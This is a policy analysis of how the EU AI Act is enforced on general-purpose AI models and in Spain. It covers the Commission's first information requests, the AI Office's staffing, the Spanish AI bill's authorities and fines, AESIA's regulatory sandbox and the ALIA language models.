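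A company can challenge a Commission decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company ordered to withdraw a model would have to ask the Court for a suspension or stop selling the model in the meantime.

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

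The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter tier, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

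The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may use any of its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the AI Board. It can also decide to do nothing.

The panel's alerts are the Act's main way to address a small model that has dangerous abilities but used too little training compute to trigger notification. An expert outside the company might know the model only from its public version and a few published tests, so Article 91 lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from the provider. The panel first met only shortly before August 2026 and may still need time to agree on what deserves an alert.

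The European Commission also opened three reporting channels when enforcement began:

- a complaint tool for anyone who believes that an AI system supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules
- a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers of models or systems
- a channel for companies that build systems on someone else's model

A Spanish user could therefore complain to the AI Office about the American company's chatbot, but the complaint tool does not cover the underlying model. The bank with the loan tool could use the third channel if the developer refused to explain the model's limits. Article 89 gives companies in the bank's position a right to complain. According to Mondaq, such a complaint does not establish a breach but can give the Office a reason to open an inquiry.

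The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable of the three. A company's documents might describe its security as good when its engineers know it is poor, and an evaluation through an API would not reveal the problem. The Office says it will treat the information confidentially. But many of the people who could report such problems work in the United States, where EU rules against retaliation would give them little practical protection.

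### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers in the week of 24 August 2026. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview on 26 August that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said the same that day (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

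This rules out 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. That date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August, which fits the Commission's own statements.

In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model and how they protect the buildings and equipment it runs on. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that follows the Code should already have most of the answers in its Safety and Security Framework and its Model Reports.

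The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Virkkunen said these companies had either not published the required summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. According to Borak, the companies that received requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission did not name the recipients or say how many received the security questions. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, so some companies may have received both sets together. Virkkunen said the security requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Whether a company received a security request is therefore only weak evidence about the safety of its model.

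### Whether companies had to answer

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as formal and legally binding. The title is misleading because, according to Mondaq, simple requests that a company may leave unanswered come under the rules on AI systems. Article 91, which governs models, has no such option and states that the provider "shall supply" the information.

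If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine, Euractiv reports. Article 101 does not require the second request, so the Commission seems to have planned a gentler procedure than it has to follow. The second request would also help the Commission in court, because a company that ignored both would find it hard to argue that it had misunderstood the first.

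Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier repeated on 1 September that the requests covered safety and copyright. When asked about the summer's break-ins, he said only that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Boursorama describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

The AI Office questioned both companies again in November, but no evaluation, corrective measure or fine against a model provider had become public by early December. Mätzler's analysis for providers, published on 2 December, still focused on the August requests. The Office may have done more than is public, since it could be conducting an evaluation it has not announced.

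Four months is a short time for a European regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously.

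That pace would be harder to defend for AI models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November. If the Commission needed two years to prove that a model was unsafe, it might fine a company for a model that nobody used any more. Binding commitments could work better than fines here, because they can cover how a company protects all its models, including future ones.

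### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to figures from Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's figure of 36 covers only the evaluation unit, but the two numbers are close enough to describe roughly the same group.

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit and more than the whole Office has now. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had similarly written in a letter of 18 May that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks.

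The Commission disagrees. In its own account of the new powers, it says that the Office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs to use them. It can also call on outsiders:

- the Scientific Panel, whose members can carry out evaluations
- Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who specialises in verifying AI systems and became the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in 2026
- contractors, whom the Commission sought through a tender for technical help with AI safety, including a part on testing AI agents
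- ENISA, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office

The contractors make the figure of 36 less alarming than it looks, but they cannot fully replace permanent staff. Officials still have to decide what to test, check the contractors' work and defend the results against a company's lawyers. The contractors also need access to the models, and getting access was already a problem with Mythos.

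A request for information takes little work to send, and a few dozen people can read the replies from 30 companies. A full evaluation takes more staff. METR has six people inside Anthropic, which invited them in, and that is a sixth of the number in the AI Office's whole unit. If the unit assigned six people to each of the six large developers that signed the Code, it would have nobody left for Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies.

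The Office also has more work since the Omnibus put it in charge of many AI systems, and Christoph expects this to add to the strain. So the Commission's claim to be ready is credible for dialogues and requests, as it showed in August, but it has not yet publicly demonstrated any readiness for evaluations.

Critics also doubt that the Office will be willing to act. In an open letter in July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged it to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told The Next Web that companies should prevent harm instead of correcting it afterwards. The Commission's preference for dialogue is reasonable when a company shares its test results, but if the company doesn't share them, its model stays on sale while the dialogue continues.

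### Pressure from the United States

Most of the frontier AI companies that the AI Office supervises are American. Help Net Security wrote in August that the new powers could increase the existing tension between the Commission and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The US administration had already complained about the Code, and a fine would make the dispute much more serious. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

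There is no public evidence that the US government has stopped or delayed any particular step under the Act. The Commission had issued no fines by December, but its small staff and a procedure only four months old would explain that as well as US pressure would. The Commission also sent its first requests within a month of getting the power to do so, when it could easily have delayed them to avoid a confrontation.

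American export controls are a more concrete obstacle, as Anthropic's need for US permission to share Mythos showed. If the Commission demanded access to such a model under Article 92 and the US government refused permission, the company could not obey both EU and US law. It could argue that a fine was disproportionate because the decision was not its own. The Commission could respond that a company that cannot let the regulator test its model should not sell it in Europe, and restrict the model under Article 93. The threat of restriction would put pressure on the company only if it already had European customers to lose.

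## What Spain can and cannot supervise

Only the Commission can make OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer change a general-purpose model, even if the model causes harm in Spain. Spain's authorities supervise AI systems, but in July 2026 the AI Omnibus moved supervision of some of the most widely used ones to the AI Office.

### Article 75 before and after the Omnibus

The original version of Article 75 of the AI Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. It did not expressly exclude national authorities. If Spaniards had complained about a chatbot from Alder, the imaginary American developer that signed the Code, a Spanish authority could have argued that it was also entitled to investigate.

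The Omnibus ended that uncertainty by making the AI Office solely responsible. It also added systems that previously belonged to national authorities:

| System | Original Article 75 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the provider's own model | AI Office, with national authorities not expressly excluded | AI Office only |
| Built on a model from another company in the provider's group | National authority | AI Office only |
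| Part of a very large online platform or search engine, on another company's model | National authority | AI Office |
| Any other system built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |

The table leaves out the exceptions for financial institutions, critical infrastructure, justice and regulated products.

The AI Office normally supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI builds it on its own models. Spain supervises the tools that companies build on someone else's model, such as those that rank job applicants or mark exams. These tools can affect people's lives more directly than chatbots can.

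It makes sense for one office to examine a chatbot that is the same in all 27 member states, especially when that office already holds the documents on the model. But a small team in the Commission then has to notice problems that may appear only in Spanish, Catalan or Basque.

### Getting information about a model

A Spanish authority may be unable to tell whether a fault comes from a company's tool or from the model inside it. If it is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the model despite making all appropriate efforts, Article 75 allows it to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply the relevant information within 30 days.

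The Spanish authority receives only the information the AI Office considers relevant and does not get access to the model to run its own tests. The procedure also covers only high-risk systems. Most requirements for those systems apply only from December 2027 or later, so Spanish authorities will have little use for the procedure before then.

Spain also has a small advisory role in supervising models through its seat on the AI Board. Under the Spanish AI bill, AESIA would coordinate the opinions Spain gives the Board on the Scientific Panel's alerts about general-purpose models.

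### Who controls AESIA

AESIA's statute, published in *Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, 2023), dates from when the AI Act was still a proposal. The government used an urgent procedure to have an agency ready in time, because it expected the proposed law to require a national supervisor that would also represent Spain on the AI Board.

The statute makes AESIA responsible for inspecting AI systems, as well as for advice, training and promoting innovative uses of AI. The agency's two sub-directorates are named after reports, testing infrastructure, certification, trends, coordination and training. Neither name includes inspection, which suggests that enforcement was not the main concern in 2023.

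AESIA is part of the ministry that makes Spain's AI policy. The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence chairs the agency and its nine-member governing council. The other members are AESIA's director, four officials from the ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The minister appoints them, and the chair has the casting vote. The council can dismiss the director if the chair proposes it.

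The statute also gives AESIA "technical independence" and full autonomy in its work, but the agency would find it hard to act independently if it had to investigate a system that the ministry had paid for. The next government will appoint a new secretary of state, who can propose a new director.

The bill is meant to fix this. It would require the government to propose new rules within six months of the law taking effect. These rules would protect AESIA from instructions, set fixed terms for its directors and limit the reasons for dismissing them. The deadline applies only to the proposal, so the current structure could last much longer.

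The bill would also make AESIA responsible for AI systems meant to influence how people vote, but only once the new rules on its independence are in force. The government evidently thought that an agency chaired by a secretary of state should not supervise these systems. The same concern applies, though less strongly, to AESIA's other work.

### Whether AESIA can already impose fines

Spanish press reports say AESIA has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. AESIA's statute seems to support the reports, because it gives the agency the task of "supervision and, where appropriate, sanction" in line with European rules.

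But the Act leaves the detailed rules on penalties for AI systems to the member states, and AESIA's charter is only a royal decree. Article 25 of the Spanish Constitution forbids penalties for conduct that was not an offence under the law in force at the time. The government also says in the bill's preamble, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, that penalties need a statute.

The AI Act already defines the banned practices and sets maximum fines, and it applies directly because it is an EU regulation. A Spanish law of 2022 also authorised the creation of AESIA. These facts are the best argument for the press reports, but neither law specifies which Spanish authority may fine a company for which breach. If AESIA fined a company today, the company could quote the bill's preamble in court and would probably win.

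AESIA therefore has a mandate to supervise but almost certainly cannot yet impose fines under the AI Act. A later Spanish law could not authorise fines for earlier conduct. If a company used a banned social-scoring tool in 2026 and stopped before that law took effect, no Spanish authority could fine it under the AI Act. If it kept using the tool, it would risk a fine for its use after that date.

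Other laws still apply in the meantime. The data protection agency can fine companies that misuse personal data in an AI system, and the Labour Inspectorate can act against employers whose use of AI breaks labour law.

### The authorities named in the bill

The bill divides the work among authorities that already know the sectors concerned:

| Authority | Main systems it would supervise |
|---|---|
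| AESIA | Employment, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services, the Act's transparency duties, and anything not assigned to another authority |
| Data protection agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Border control and migration, and most biometric identification outside policing and the courts |
| General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the courts | Systems used by courts and the police |
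| Banco de España | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The same software could have different supervisors depending on who uses it. If a shop used a program to guess customers' emotions from their faces, AESIA would supervise it. The AEPD would supervise the program if border guards used it, and the judiciary council would if the police did.

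The government justifies the division by the need for expertise. The Act also requires the authorities that supervise policing, borders and justice to have special guarantees of independence, which rules out AESIA in its present form. But the judiciary council's main job is to govern judges, and it would need technical staff to inspect police software.

The bill has several ways to keep the authorities consistent with each other. Before making a decision that could affect another authority's powers, an authority would have to ask for that authority's opinion, which would be due within ten working days. AESIA would also chair a joint commission, but the commission's decisions would not bind the judiciary council or independent authorities such as the AEPD.

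If a product regulator lacked the staff or money to supervise AI, AESIA could take over its role until the regulator was ready. AESIA could not take over from the financial and insurance supervisors, though they could ask it for help.

### The fines in the bill

The bill sets four levels of maximum fine, each a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
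|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a system for a banned practice | €35 million | 7% |
| Not reporting a serious incident with a high-risk system | €15 million | 3% |
| Serious breaches, such as selling a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Minor breaches, such as giving an authority incomplete information | €500,000 | 0.5% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts can apply. A company that admits responsibility gets a 25% reduction, and one that also pays voluntarily before the decision gets another 25%.

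A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €20 million for selling a defective high-risk system, or up to €10 million with both reductions. If the system then caused a serious incident, the maximum fine for not reporting it would be €60 million.

Higher fines for failing to report incidents give companies a good reason to report them, since authorities learn about many incidents only from the companies. But the maximum fine for the defective system itself is low. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover when a provider breaches its duties for high-risk systems. The government's limits fit within the Act's, as it says, but for most breaches by large companies it set the percentage at a third of what the Act allows.

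Besides fines, an authority could have a system withdrawn or disconnected after a banned practice or a serious incident if the system posed a serious or unacceptable risk. In urgent cases it could act before opening formal proceedings, for up to three months.

The bill is less clear about model providers. Its preamble excludes offences that EU law leaves to the Commission to supervise, yet its Article 3 applies the law to providers of general-purpose models. But none of the bill's offences concerns the duties in Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, so a Spanish authority could not use Article 3 to fine Alder for protecting its model weights badly. It might be able to fine Alder for giving the authority misleading answers, because that offence applies to "any operator" and the AI Act's definition of an operator includes providers.

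The bill also makes AESIA the default authority for any ban added after the original Act, but its list of offences covers only the original eight bans. The Omnibus has since added a ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. Because the bill has no matching offence, AESIA would probably have no power to fine the maker of such a system unless Parliament adds the new ban to the list.

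### Public bodies

Under the bill, Spanish authorities could not fine a public body. They would declare the breach, issue a warning and order the body to correct it. Officials could still face disciplinary proceedings. The exemption is lawful because the AI Act lets each member state decide whether to fine its public authorities.

A fine on a public hospital would mostly move money from one public budget to another, and patients might suffer from the loss. But public bodies use AI for some of the decisions that people can least avoid, and a warning has few consequences for them. The exemption from fines would not protect a private company that sold a defective system to a hospital.

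The bill relies partly on transparency instead. Every central government body would have to provide information about the AI systems it uses and appoint an official to oversee their use. A public inventory would list the systems used in electronic administrative procedures.

However, these rules do not apply to regional or local governments, which run most public hospitals and schools. They also exempt systems that detect benefit fraud, and they limit what the inventory may reveal about systems that detect tax fraud. There are good reasons not to tell fraudsters how these systems work, but a wrong result can leave an innocent person without income. The bill could have required the government to publish error rates without revealing the detection methods.

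### The data protection agency's criticism

Spain's data protection agency, AEPD (2026), reviewed an earlier draft of the law with 37 articles and objected most strongly to its budget. The government had estimated that the law would cost nothing, because the other authorities could sign agreements with AESIA for technical help and AESIA already had the staff to provide it.

The AEPD replied that this would breach Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. Technical help from AESIA would not cover work such as handling complaints, withdrawing products or warning the public. The AEPD estimated that it needed €3 million for an AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts, and €450,000 more for powers added in a later draft.

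The 38 posts alone would slightly outnumber the 36 people evaluating models at the AI Office in July 2026. The real need may be smaller, as an agency has an interest in asking for more staff and the government later gave the judiciary council responsibility for the policing systems that the AEPD had not wanted. The need is certainly more than zero, but the bill still contained no funding when it reached Congress. Extra money would have been hard to find because the government had not managed to present a state budget since the 2023 election (López-Carrasco, 2026).

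The AEPD also defended its independence. It did not want to depend on agreements with AESIA, but the government added only that AESIA's support must not affect another authority's independence. The AEPD did not want a ministry department to be able to penalise it when it certified AI systems for the police or border guards, either. The government largely accepted this point and exempted authorities in that role from the department's supervision.

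Under the Act, the police may use live facial recognition in public only if national law allows it and sets detailed rules for authorising it. The AEPD pointed out that the draft penalised police forces for acting without an authorisation but included no procedure for getting one. The government did not fix this in the bill. Since the police are a public body, the penalty for acting without an authorisation would be a warning.

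### The bill after the election

Pedro Sánchez called the election on 5 October 2026. As far as the published record shows, the AI bill was then before the Congress committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation. The deadline for amendments had been 30 June. Under Article 207 of Congress's standing orders, unfinished business, including the AI bill, lapses when the chamber dissolves, except for a few matters that the Constitution reserves for Congress's standing committee.

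The bill has therefore almost certainly lapsed, though this is inferred from the rule and the dates, not from an official notice. The next government can reintroduce the same text, but Congress would have to start again.

The incoming majority could easily pass a new law. An organic law needs an absolute majority in Congress, which is 176 votes, and the Partido Popular, Vox and an ally in Navarre together have 186, according to RTVE. The Partido Popular could also pass the law with the Socialists, who have 116 seats and whose government wrote the bill. The Senate is unlikely to block it, since the Partido Popular and Vox will together have 156 senators, according to Antena 3.

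Only the parts on elections and police biometrics need the absolute majority in Congress required for an organic law. The government could pass everything else, including nearly all the fines, as an ordinary law with more votes for than against.

The seat numbers do not show what either party wants from an AI law, but neither can remove duties that come from the EU. They can choose different authorities, make AESIA more or less independent, and decide whether public bodies should pay fines. They must still set penalties, which Article 99 of the Act requires of every member state.

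A decree-law would be faster. It has the force of a statute, and the government can adopt one in urgent cases, but Congress must approve it within 30 days. The government would have to explain why rules that Spain has been due to adopt since August 2025 are urgent now, and the decree-law could not include the parts that need an organic law.

Even if the new prime minister took office in early January 2027, Spain would have only about eleven months before the high-risk requirements began to apply.

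### One harmful tool and several authorities

Encina, an imaginary Spanish insurer, builds a tool on Alder's model to price health policies for individuals. The tool misreads abbreviations in Spanish medical records and puts some people with mild conditions in the highest risk group. One woman cannot afford the price she is quoted, delays her treatment and suffers serious harm to her health. Suppose this happens in January 2028, after Spain has passed the bill unchanged.

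Pricing health insurance for individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, so the insurance directorate supervises Encina's tool. A similar tool for car insurance would not be on that list, and AESIA would supervise the few duties that applied.

Encina is both the provider and the deployer of the tool. It must report the incident to the insurance directorate as soon as it establishes that the tool probably caused the harm, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The woman can complain through AESIA, which has ten working days to pass her complaint to the directorate. Her complaint does not make her a party to any penalty proceedings. A fine would not compensate her, so she would have to sue Encina for damages.

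The directorate can quickly establish that the tool made a mistake, but it may not know why. It would start with the information that Alder must give companies that build on its model. If that was not enough and Alder did not answer further questions, the directorate could send a request to the AI Office. After up to 30 days, it might learn one of two things:

- Alder had warned its customers that the model was unreliable with medical abbreviations, and Encina ignored the warning. The directorate could then fine Encina for selling a system that did not meet the requirements.
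- Alder knew about the weakness and left it out of its documentation. Only the Commission could fine Alder for that.

In either case, the directorate could prevent more harm by making Encina stop using the tool, without first deciding who was at fault.

The AEPD could also investigate, because the tool processes health data. Encina might object to a second fine, since the bill forbids two penalties for the same facts on the same legal grounds. The AEPD could reply that data protection law protects a different interest from the AI Act. Even if a court agreed, the bill would require the insurance directorate to take into account any fine the AEPD had already imposed for the same conduct.

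| Authority | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance directorate | Inspect the tool, suspend it and fine Encina | Test or restrict Alder's model |
| AESIA | Pass on the complaint, lend experts, help coordinate the response and publish the fine | Take over the case because the directorate lacked staff |
| AEPD | Investigate Encina's use of health data | Enforce the high-risk requirements for this tool |
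| AI Office | Question Alder and evaluate its model | Supervise Encina's tool |
| Banco de España, CNMV and the judiciary council | Nothing under the AI Act in this case | – |

If Encina had bought the finished tool from Alder instead of building it, the AI Office would supervise Alder as the provider of both the model and the tool. The insurance directorate would supervise only how Encina used the tool, for example whether Encina followed the instructions and had competent staff check the results. The directorate could still fine Encina for failing to do so.

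If the same harm happened in December 2026, the Spanish insurer that built and used the tool could not be fined under the AI Act. The high-risk requirements would not yet apply, and no Spanish statute would give the insurance directorate power to impose fines under the Act. The AEPD could act under data protection law, and the woman could go to court. The Commission, however, could already fine Alder, the American developer, for withholding information about the model.

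## Spain's voluntary schemes, testing programme and public models

The Spanish government planned to supervise AI companies with their consent before it had any law to enforce. According to the preamble to AESIA's statute, published in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), the agency could meanwhile award quality seals, promote two voluntary schemes for AI companies, and run a testing programme.

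### Seals, a pact and a code

The seals would have certified "quality and responsibility" in AI. AESIA was to use them for voluntary supervision until the European rules arrived. The statute also gives the agency the task of creating a voluntary certification framework for private companies, with no end date.

Spain had little time to use the seals as planned. *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a study for the Spanish think tank Funcas, dates the start of AESIA's operations to February 2025. The Act's first bans began to apply that same month, and a seal has little value if it only certifies that a company obeys the law.

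A seal would still make sense for high-risk systems, because their requirements do not apply until December 2027. A hospital could use it to find suppliers that had prepared early. But if AESIA certified a system and later had to investigate it, the agency would be judging its own approval. A Spanish seal would also have no legal effect for a frontier model, since the Commission decides whether the provider complies with the Act.

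The government also expected AESIA to promote the EU's AI Pact, a Commission scheme in which companies promise to apply parts of the Act early. Such promises serve little purpose once the duties apply, as they have for providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025.

The last voluntary scheme was a code of good practice for generative AI, which the EU and the United States were preparing in their joint Trade and Technology Council. The AI Act then provided for a different code, which most large developers have now signed.

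### Who could join the testing programme

The testing programme, known as a regulatory sandbox, went furthest. In a sandbox, companies try out a product or a set of rules under an authority's supervision. BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) created Spain's sandbox while the EU was still negotiating the Act, so the government used the Council's draft of November 2022 as its reference text.

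Companies and public bodies could apply with an AI system they had developed under their own name. They had to be resident in Spain, have a permanent establishment there or belong to a group led by a Spanish member. An American developer could therefore have applied through a Spanish establishment. An organisation that only used a system could take part if the system's provider joined too.

The decree admitted high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and "foundation models", the older name for general-purpose models. It excluded military systems and several practices that the Act now bans, such as social scoring.

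The government included general-purpose systems because other companies could build them into many products, some of them high-risk. That is a good reason to study them, but it concerns the products and has little to do with the dangers, such as help with weapons or loss of control, that led the EU to create a stricter tier for models.

Officials scored each application on its innovation, social impact, transparency and maturity, among other criteria. Small companies and start-ups got credit for their size. For a foundation model, officials would also consider how easily people could deploy it and how much it might affect the economy and society.

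### Twelve systems, none of them a frontier model

The ministry opened the call for applications on 20 December 2024 and decided four months later. Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) lists 12 successful applications and 29 refusals. The ministry took up to two of the best systems in each sector, then added one more medical system for variety:

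| Sector | Systems admitted | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Access to services and aid | Credit scoring from bank transactions; transcription of emergency communications in Galicia | 77.00; 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Age verification; a surveillance product | 78.85; 72.13 |
| Employment | Ranking of job applicants; a matching tool | 77.08; 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring of infrastructure; cybersecurity | 81.50; 71.08 |
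| Machinery | An assistant for machine operators at Airbus | 63.33 |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi Health Manager; CL@UDIA; prevention of metabolic diseases | 69.60; 68.20; 60.45 |

The limit of two systems per sector kept out some strong candidates. The Galician health service's generative AI tool for searching medical records scored 67.47 but missed out because two other medical systems scored higher. The matching tool got in with 53.98 because it faced less competition among employment systems. The limit was reasonable for a programme meant to produce guidance for many kinds of company, but no system for education, migration or justice got in, so the programme offered no direct experience of those sectors.

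The ministry rejected nine applications because their documents did not show that the system was high-risk. One was for CapibaraGPT, which a Galician cooperative had submitted in the machinery category. The decree allowed general-purpose models, but the ministry applied the high-risk test to all nine applications.

The requirement for a high-risk use fits general-purpose models badly. A language model on its own has no fixed purpose, and it usually becomes part of a high-risk system only when someone uses it for a task such as ranking job applicants or assessing patients. By imposing this requirement, the ministry made the sandbox a test of products, whatever model they contained.

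### What participants did

Participants received draft guides and technical specifications and changed their systems to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. They then assessed their own compliance, including their plans for monitoring the systems after sale, and told the ministry how to improve the guides.

Under the decree, participants received no payment and the self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox. A company whose product needed official certification under another law still had to get it. The *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) offered participants a certificate and an evaluation report, the closest the programme came to a seal.

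The ministry held the programme's closing event on 12 June 2026. It put the programme's cost at about €4.3 million, paid from Spain's recovery plan (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). That is about €360,000 for each system admitted, although most of the benefit was meant to go to companies outside the programme.

Those companies got 16 guides, which AESIA published in December 2025, six months before the closing event. AESIA (2025) describes them as the result of the sandbox's work and experience. ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025) divides them into introductory guides, technical guides and self-assessment material, and mentions risk management, quality and data governance among the subjects.

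The guides are probably the most useful result of Spain's voluntary work. Encina, the imaginary insurer, would have had about two years to use them before the high-risk requirements applied. They could also help Encina decide what to ask Alder, the developer of the underlying model, before building a tool on that model.

The guides are much less useful to Alder itself. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) presented them as guides for high-risk systems. The maker of such a system can start from its purpose, such as pricing health insurance, and work out what might go wrong. Alder has to look for dangerous abilities that its customers never asked for, and find out whether its model is hiding them. It would learn more about how to do this from the Code.

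### Spain as a model provider

Spain also funds ALIA, a family of open language models for Spanish and the country's other official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre, trains the models on its MareNostrum 5 computer. Rodríguez Fernández lists ALIA among the projects in the government's AI strategy, which had €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, after €600 million for the previous three years. The sandbox's €4.3 million is about 0.3% of that €1.5 billion.

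The largest ALIA model at the family's launch in January 2025 was ALIA-40b, which has about 40 billion parameters. Its training used roughly 9 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that gives:

6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

ALIA-40b is therefore well above the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, 10²³ operations, but reaches only about a fifth of the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A small error in the token count would not change either result, because a model of this size passes the lower threshold after about 420 billion tokens and the higher one only after about 42 trillion.

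The Commission would also have little reason to designate ALIA-40b individually. The model is far less capable than frontier models, and nothing suggests that it has the reach of a popular chatbot.

Because the centre released the model's weights under a permissive licence, it can probably use the exemption for open-source models. It would then need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The model came out before August 2025, so the centre has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

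The Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies. The Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, but free supply can count as commercial. The centre might argue that it is not a provider because it gives its models away, but that argument would be weak if the government promoted ALIA to businesses as something to build products on.

As a lower-tier model, ALIA-40b needs no adversarial testing or systemic-risk assessment under the AI Act. This is defensible because a criminal who wanted an open model to help with a cyberattack could download a much stronger one. A ministry that used ALIA to answer questions about taxes or benefits would still need to test it, because a wrong answer could cost someone money even if the model poses no systemic risk.

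### Who would supervise ALIA

The Commission supervises ALIA as a model, just as it supervises OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Article 101 has no exemption for public bodies, so the Commission could in principle fine the Barcelona centre up to €15 million. Under the Spanish bill, by contrast, a national authority could only warn a public body.

A chatbot built on ALIA by the centre would normally come under the AI Office too, but one built by the tax agency would normally come under a Spanish authority, in most cases AESIA.

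Inspecting a public chatbot built on ALIA would test AESIA's independence from the ministry, because an inspector who found a serious fault would be criticising one of the ministry's best-known projects. The bill's promised protection against instructions would matter more in such a case than in one against a private company.

In September 2026, the Commission's list of Code signatories included neither the Barcelona centre nor any other well-known Spanish developer. Accexible, a health technology company from Bilbao, is one of the early signatories no longer listed.

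Signing would not change much about how the centre works, since providers of open models in the lower tier have few duties. It would give the centre a place on the signatories' taskforce, and Spain a technical voice there, for almost no extra work. However, the taskforce's most important questions concern models that the centre does not make.

The centre could contribute more as one of the Commission's outside evaluators, because it has people who have trained a large model and the computers to run one. Researchers in Barcelona could check whether safeguards that work in English also work in Spanish, Catalan, Basque or Galician, which Commission staff in Brussels might not think to test. They would get access to the models through the Commission's powers, so Spain would not need to pass a new law or rely on the developer's goodwill.

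### AESIA's ideas laboratory

In April 2026 AESIA gained a group of outside advisers. According to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), the agency's Ideas Laboratory has an advisory committee of about 30 people from universities, public bodies, business associations and trade unions. The laboratory chose four subjects for its first year:

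- the effects of AI on women's image and dignity
- disinformation
- the safety of children online
- jobs

Disinformation overlaps with harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. The laboratory's list omits the other three, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The minister, Óscar López, presented the laboratory on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the timing alone explains why the list does not reflect that model.

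The subjects also suit AESIA, which can act against an app that produces fake nudes, whereas the AI Office supervises the models that might help someone make a weapon. But ministers still have to decide how to protect Spanish hospitals and banks from frontier models, whoever supervises the developers, and the laboratory's first-year programme is of little help with that.

López also announced that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI would hold its first meeting in Madrid later that month. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations to create the panel, which has 40 independent experts. It is meant to inform governments about new risks through annual reports, and it does not supervise companies.

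### Banks and cyber defence after Mythos

Spain's clearest response to Mythos concerned banks. Rodríguez Fernández writes that the Banco de España asked for wider access to the model, as did the European Commission and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. He argues that models like Mythos turn cyber risk from a problem for individual banks into one for the whole financial system, because many banks run the same software and attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them at once.

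He considers Spain particularly exposed. Its three largest banks hold about 72% of the market, and regulators consider one bank, Santander, important to the global financial system. BBVA, another large bank, had extended its use of OpenAI's tools to all 120,000 employees by December 2025. This is a different kind of dependence, since an outage or fault at OpenAI could affect the bank without any attacker.

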